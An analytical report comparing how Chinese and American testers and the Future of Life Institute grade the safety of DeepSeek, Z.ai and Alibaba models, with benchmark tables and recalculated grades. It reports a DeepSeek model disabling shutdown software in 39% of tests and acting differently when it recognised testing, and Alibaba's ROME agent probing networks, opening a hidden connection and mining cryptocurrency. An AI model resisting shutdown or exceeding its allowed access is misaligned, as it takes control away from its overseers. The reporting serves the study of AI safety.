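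Both results can be right, because a weak model that agrees to every request can be in the green zone and still fail a jailbreak test by a wide margin. The laboratory tested whether the model could carry out dangerous attacks and judged the result against a fixed threshold. CAISI's jailbreak test measured whether the model would try to help and compared the result with those of American models. The two testers roughly agreed on the model's ability. In CAISI's tests, R1-0528 solved 35.5% of the hacking exercises in CyBench, less than half of GPT-5's 73.5%.

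CAISI's result is the more useful of the two for judging DeepSeek's practice, because a model refuses requests only if its developer trains it to. The laboratory's green-zone rating also covered only models available by July 2025. A year later, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities about equal to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so weak safeguards in a Chinese model matter more now than they did then.

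The language of the questions can also change an evaluation's conclusion, at least on politics. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects, the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. It would have seemed fairly open to a tester who used only English, but one of the most censored models available to a tester who used only Chinese. The gap is not the same for every Chinese company. In the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the party's narratives appeared consistently in both languages, according to iHLS.

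The way CAISI accessed the models favours the American companies. It ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers without additional filters, but for the safeguard tests it used Opus and GPT models with the filters from their public versions. CAISI acknowledges that testing Z.ai's own hosted service might have given different results. The American models CAISI lists for this comparison are all closed, so part of the gap in refusals may come from the difference between open and closed models rather than from how carefully each company trained its model.

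The choice is still reasonable for assessing what someone could do with a downloaded copy. It favors Z.ai in one respect, because CAISI left in place the model's trained refusals, which users can remove. It is less fair as an assessment of how Z.ai protects customers of its own service.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group without state backing, ran 34 tests of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026 through the public interface to the company's hosted service, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun found improvements on earlier V4 models, but when warned that shutdown was imminent, the new model disabled the software intended to shut it down in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun noted that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently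 in ordinary use.

Fangcun named DeepSeek's model in its results, but CAICT did not name the coding models in its own. Customers who read CAICT's report learn that two of 15 models are high-risk but not which ones to avoid, and the findings don't damage any developer's reputation. CAISI names the models but keeps its questions on cyber and biology safeguards private, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

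Evaluators have good reason to keep some questions private, because developers can train a model on public ones. DeepSeek V4 was about level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but closer to an eight-month-old model on CAISI's set, which included private tests. Withholding the names of the models does not prevent developers from training on the questions.

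### Where the testers agree

The Chinese and American results agree most clearly on agents. CAICT found that agents on phones and other devices produced little harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused most malicious questions about hacking but worked through every exploit task. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either. The developers seem to have trained their models to recognise harmful questions better than harmful tasks.

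Testers on both sides also found that Chinese models are too easy to misuse for cyberattacks. CAICT reported a refusal rate of less than 40% under advanced attacks, and CAISI found that R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests. These figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. But the two testers reached a similar conclusion about safeguards, even though CAICT had reason to be lenient with companies in its own network and CAISI had political reasons to be harsh.

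There is less agreement on biology. Shanghai AI Laboratory couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models, including American ones. CAISI found a clear gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models in how often they answered sensitive questions. CAICT's published tests don't cover biology.

This agreement greatly weakens the mismatched-norms explanation as it applies to the choice of risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested earlier DeepSeek and Qwen models in all five categories of dangerous capability that FLI's grading sheets left blank for V4 and Qwen 3.5 Max. Because the laboratory is Chinese and state-backed, DeepSeek and Alibaba can hardly call these categories foreign.

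The explanation is more convincing for how much weight each risk deserves. CAICT gives loss of control a medium-low priority, while FLI devotes one of its six domains to it. CAICT wrote that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, and that Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic law, policy and values. A company that followed CAICT's priorities and all its recommendations would still score badly in FLI's Existential Safety domain.

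Chinese testers differ in how they publish results. CAICT keeps its results anonymous, which fits a system in which companies answer to the authorities and not to the public. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its findings in English and named every model, so a Chinese developer that published its own test results would be following a Chinese example.

Chinese and American norms on political content are incompatible. CAISI marks DeepSeek's models down for repeating the Communist Party's narratives, while Chinese rules require models to uphold "core socialist values". CAICT and Ant Group faulted R1 because sensitive subjects appeared in its reasoning. A Chinese company therefore cannot fully satisfy both governments with the same model, and a poor result on CAISI's political questions is not evidence that the company neglects cyber or biological risks.

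## Working through the grades of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba

A poor result on CAISI's political questions is easy to set aside when the subject is biological weapons. The marks behind the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades are harder to sort. For each indicator, a reader can ask three questions in order:

1. Does the criterion depend on an institution that the company doesn't belong to and has little reason to join? If so, a low mark reflects mismatched norms, and the other questions don't arise.
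2. Is there evidence, in any language, that the company does the work? If the company says it doesn't, the explanation is poor practice. If there is a concrete sign of unpublished work, the explanation is missing evidence. If there is only silence, the answer is unknown.
3. If there is evidence, is the work good enough? If not, the explanation is again poor practice.

The order matters because a reader who started with the evidence would count a missing report to the G7 as a failure of safety work. Some criteria also measure disclosure itself. Under those criteria, failing to publish a required document is the practice being graded, so unpublished work could not improve the mark.

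### Sorting eleven indicators

The table answers the questions using the evidence FLI had collected by 3 June 2026. "Met" means there is little or no shortcoming to explain, and a question mark means the answer is doubtful.

| Indicator | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima reporting | Norms | Norms | Norms |
| EU code of practice | Norms? | Norms? | Norms? |
| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | Norms? | Norms? | Met? |
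| Watermarking | Met? | Met? | Met? |
| Whistleblowing policy | Unknown | Practice? | Practice? |
| System prompts | Practice | Practice | Practice |
| Safety framework | Practice | Practice | Practice |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Unknown | Missing evidence? | Unknown |
| External testing before release | Unknown | Practice | Unknown |
| Benchmark results | Practice | Met? | Met? |
| Safety incidents and response | Practice | Met? | Met? |

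China is not in the G7, so a Chinese company has little reason to report to it. The company may have more reason to sign the EU code, because signing is a way to show compliance with EU law on general-purpose AI, which could matter to any developer with European customers.

The criterion on fine-tuning (further training that can strip out a model's safeguards) favours closed models. DeepSeek and Z.ai release the weights of their flagships, and FLI found no tamper-resistant safeguards in them. Mistral has the same problem, so the disadvantage comes from how a model is released rather than from its country of origin. This only partly excuses DeepSeek and Z.ai, because they chose to release the weights. Alibaba releases the weights of less powerful Qwen models but not those of its flagship, Qwen 3.5 Max, so open release can't excuse the lack of published tests on that flagship.

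FLI gives all three Chinese companies a shared "Yes" on watermarking, but found none at Anthropic. It bases the "Yes" on China's labelling standard and the government's enforcement of it, and cites no product from any of the three. The standard requires a hidden label only in a file's metadata, whereas Google's SynthID marks the text itself by influencing which words the model chooses. The "Yes" is good evidence of a legal duty but weaker evidence of what each company does, and it doesn't show that downloaded copies of their models label their output.

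FLI's findings on whistleblowing at Alibaba are hard to reconcile. FLI says that Alibaba has no clear whistleblowing channel, but also lists it among the companies whose track record is inconsistent with their policy, citing retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault. That case didn't concern AI, but it could discourage someone from reporting a dangerous model. Even so, Alibaba got a D-minus in Governance & Accountability, while DeepSeek and Z.ai, with no reported retaliation, each got an F.

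Z.ai answered a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing, but FLI doesn't list it among the four companies that published a policy or supplied details of one. This suggests that Z.ai has no developed policy, though it may have an informal channel. DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so its practice is unknown.

According to FLI, six of the nine companies publish neither their system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before a user's conversation begins) nor a specification of how their models should behave. Google DeepMind and Meta are among the six, so the Chinese companies' practice, though poor by FLI's standard, is ordinary for the industry.

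### What the grading sheets say about frameworks and tests

FLI's own notes are evidence against attributing the missing safety frameworks to mismatched norms. They describe a voluntary Chinese standard on AI risk management, under which organisations should identify risks, plan responses with named responsibilities and deadlines, and keep monitoring the results. The standard's list of risk sources includes loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the sheets, FLI writes that no Chinese standard, even a recommended one, explicitly addresses frontier risks, which seems too broad given that list.

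FLI's sheet on frameworks also blurs the differences between the three companies by putting them in one column. The column cites the July 2025 version of the industry alliance's commitments, including a passage on misuse in high-risk settings that CAICT added after the companies had signed the December 2024 version. It doesn't mention that Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, although FLI lists Mistral's signature. Reviewers could find Z.ai's signature under Information Sharing, but not every reviewer grades every domain. This may be why Z.ai gained no visible credit for it in Safety Frameworks.

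Four of the six Risk Assessment indicators account for most of the gap between Chinese and American companies: dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, external testing and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws). The other two contribute little because no company reported a human uplift trial for its current flagship model or an independent review of its own safety evaluations. A human uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

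Z.ai gets "missing evidence" for dangerous-capability evaluations because it mentioned final safety evaluations of GLM-5 without giving details. That grade is doubtful, since those evaluations may not have covered weapons or cyberattacks. For external testing, the grade follows from Z.ai's answer that it commissioned none. This criterion doesn't require foreign testers, because a Chinese developer that distrusts American ones could turn to Shanghai AI Laboratory or another domestic group.

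### Benchmark results

The FLI sheets contain four sets of benchmarks. The table shows the average for each set, plus two tests from the fourth set, which comes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.1 | Qwen 3.6 Max | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is safer) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is safer) | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
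| TrustLLM (higher is safer) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| CAIS average (lower is safer) | 60.2 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 34.8 | 57.7 |
| Attacks on agents (lower is safer) | 90.9 | 75.8 | no result | 44.5 | 68.0 |
| Hazardous virology questions (lower is safer) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 42.3 | 99.5 |

FLI describes the virology figure as a refusal rate, but lower scores are better in the CAIS average, so the figure must be the share of hazardous questions that a model did not refuse. DeepSeek's model refused none of them, but Gemini refused almost none.

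Alibaba's Qwen had the highest HELM Safety average of the models with results, just above GPT-5.5's 0.97. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had the highest AIR-Bench score and did slightly better than Claude when testers pressured models to lie. These results support the C-minus each company got for Current Harms.

Excessive caution can explain only part of GLM's low HELM average. Its worst result was 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness, so GLM may refuse too many harmless requests. But its 0.81 on SimpleSafetyTests was the lowest of the eight models with results, and its 0.80 on HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks, was sixth best. DeepSeek did worse on HarmBench, with 0.68, and scored 0.49 on a test of social discrimination.

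Some of the averages aren't fully comparable. Qwen has no result for attacks on agents, a test on which most of the models did badly. A score above about 80 on that test would have made its CAIS average worse than DeepSeek's. Gemini's HELM average leaves out a zero on the discrimination test, and including it would lower the average from 0.87 to 0.70.

FLI also graded different versions of some models in different domains. The benchmark scores are for GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, while Risk Assessment covered GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max. A good benchmark score for the newer Qwen therefore can't replace safety tests of the older one.

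### Recalculating the grades without two domains

If mismatched norms caused most of the gap, removing the domains with the most indicators tied to particular norms should reduce it sharply. These domains are Information Sharing, which includes indicators on the G7 process, the EU code and system prompts, and Governance & Accountability, which includes one on public whistleblowing policies.

The calculation starts from the published letters, with an F as zero, a D-minus as 0.7, a D as 1.0 and a C-minus as 1.7. (The web page of the Future of Life Institute lists values only for whole letters, but the full report also has values for plus and minus grades.) For Z.ai, the average of all six domains is

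(0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) / 6 = 3.4 / 6 ≈ 0.57.

Without Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, it is

(0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0) / 4 = 2.4 / 4 = 0.60.

The same steps for the other companies give these results:

| Company | Six domains | Four domains | Four-domain range that fits the published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 3.4 / 6 ≈ 0.57 | 2.4 / 4 = 0.60 | 0.82 to 1.07 |
| Alibaba | 4.1 / 6 ≈ 0.68 | 2.4 / 4 = 0.60 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
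| DeepSeek | 1.4 / 6 ≈ 0.23 | 0.7 / 4 ≈ 0.18 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| Anthropic | 15.3 / 6 = 2.55 | 9.0 / 4 = 2.25 | 2.25 to 2.42 |

Removing the two domains barely helps Z.ai and slightly lowers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic loses more because these are its two best domains.

The letters understate the scores because FLI appears to round down, so the table also gives a range. Z.ai's published score of 0.88 means that its six domain scores add up to about 5.28. Its F in Governance & Accountability could be worth 0 to 0.7 points, and its D in Information Sharing 1.0 to 1.3. Together these contribute 1.0 to 2.0 points, so the other four domains must contribute 3.28 to 4.28, an average of 0.82 to 1.07.

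Z.ai could therefore gain up to 0.19 from the removal, enough to raise its grade from D-minus to D. Alibaba would gain at most 0.01, and DeepSeek would still have an F. Z.ai would still trail Anthropic by at least 1.18 points, about two-thirds of the 1.78-point gap in the published scores.

A more generous test gives each Chinese company Anthropic's grades in the two domains instead of removing those domains. Using the published letter grades, Z.ai and Alibaba would rise to 1.45 and DeepSeek to 1.17, still far below Anthropic's 2.55. The two domains then account for 40% to 45% of the gap. Norms in those domains could explain at most this share, and probably explain much less. Both domains also contain criteria that make sense in China, such as reporting serious incidents to the government, which Chinese law already requires in some cases.

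The rest of the index still favors public evidence under either calculation. Companies are graded on published plans in the Safety Frameworks domain, and they get no credit under Risk Assessment for a confidential test unless they tell FLI about it. Even an excellent study of biological risks would not raise Alibaba's recalculated grade if the company had given it only to a regulator.

### DeepSeek

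DeepSeek's F is the best supported of the three grades, because it depends least on what the company may have kept private. If DeepSeek published tests of V4 good enough to match Meta's D-plus in Risk Assessment, its overall score would rise by at most 1.3 / 6, or about 0.22, even if its present F there is worth zero. Its score would then go from 0.47 to 0.69, just short of a D-minus.

There is also direct evidence of poor practice that has nothing to do with Western norms. FLI's sheet on incidents reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records, including users' chats in plain text and authentication tokens. Wiz found no security contact and had to send mass e-mails and guess at employees' LinkedIn profiles. Somebody closed the database within about half an hour, but DeepSeek never replied. The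 reports date from 2025, after DeepSeek had promised in the December 2024 commitments to encrypt operational data and control access to it.

DeepSeek has published a policy on systemic risks since the July grades, which should improve its mark for Safety Frameworks. If reviewers gave the policy a D, as they did xAI's framework, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by at most 0.17, to 0.64. To leave the failing range, DeepSeek would also need better results in another domain. Publishing its tests could improve those results, but it is not yet known whether DeepSeek tests its flagship models for the ability to help with biological or chemical weapons.

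### Z.ai

Z.ai's D-minus mostly reflects poor practice, and some of the best evidence for that comes from its own survey answers about its framework and outside testing. The table has more "practice" entries than "unknown" ones for Z.ai partly because the company answered FLI's questions. These entries don't show that Z.ai tests less than Alibaba or DeepSeek, which may also have commissioned no outside testing.

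The grade may undervalue Z.ai's preparations for emergencies. FLI's sheet on incidents lists survey answers about rollbacks, drills and a duty roster under Alibaba, which didn't submit the survey. The measures match those Z.ai reported, so FLI seems to have put them in the wrong row. Reviewers also received the full survey answers and may have noticed the error. With equal weights, moving this indicator from the bottom to the top of the scale would change an overall score by 4 / 54, or about 0.07. That wouldn't change either company's letter grade, but it is far more than the 0.01 points that separate them.

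Mismatched norms explain little of the rest of Z.ai's D-minus. One criticism in FLI's sheets comes from China's own National Cyber Security Information Centre, which found that Z.ai's chatbot Qingyan had collected more data than users had authorised. The grade was a fair summary of Z.ai's practice in June 2026. The delayed release of GLM-5.3's weights later that summer is a reason to expect a better Risk Assessment grade, provided Z.ai publishes what it tested.

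### Alibaba

Alibaba has the widest gap between how its models behave and what it reports about testing them. Qwen matched or beat Claude on two of the four benchmark sets, yet Alibaba got an F in Risk Assessment because it published nothing relevant about Qwen 3.5 Max. FLI credits Alibaba with safety work in both its Qwen team and its security team, so a shortage of staff probably doesn't explain the lack of published results.

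Alibaba has also reported an embarrassing incident. During a training run, its experimental agent ROME began to probe internal networks without being told to. It opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. A company firewall, not the researchers, detected the activity. Alibaba's staff described the episode in a paper, which is to the company's credit and provides useful evidence about loss of control. But the incident shows that the research team had not been watching the agent closely enough.

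This makes unpublished evidence more plausible for Alibaba than for DeepSeek, but that isn't enough to raise the grade. Alibaba didn't answer FLI's survey, and nothing in the sheets indicates that it tested Qwen 3.5 Max for any of the dangerous capabilities. The D-minus is a fair grade for what outsiders can check. How much Alibaba tests in private is unknown, but the company could improve its grade more easily than DeepSeek by publishing results it may already have.

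### Common errors in reading the grades

- Some readers take an F as proof that a company does no safety work. FLI's scale invites this, because it defines an F in Risk Assessment as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". A blank column in the grading sheet supports the first part of that definition. The second part needs evidence about the model or about actual harm.

- Others treat compliance with Chinese law as frontier safety. AIR-Bench tests whether models refuse requests that government rules and company policies prohibit, and GLM-5.1 refused 94% of them. But it refused fewer than 2% of the hazardous virology questions. A developer can train a model to meet a regulator's demands on content and leave a biological risk almost untouched.

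- A good model score is easy to mistake for good governance. Qwen's 0.98 on HELM Safety doesn't reveal who at Alibaba could stop a release. The reverse mistake is to read an overall grade as a safety rating for a product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

- Comparing editions without checking the method can turn a change in the index into a story about a company. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Current Harms had seven indicators, four of them benchmark sets. By July 2026 it had nine, still with four benchmark sets. With even weights, the benchmarks' share of the domain fell from 57% to 44%, so the same benchmark results could produce a different grade.
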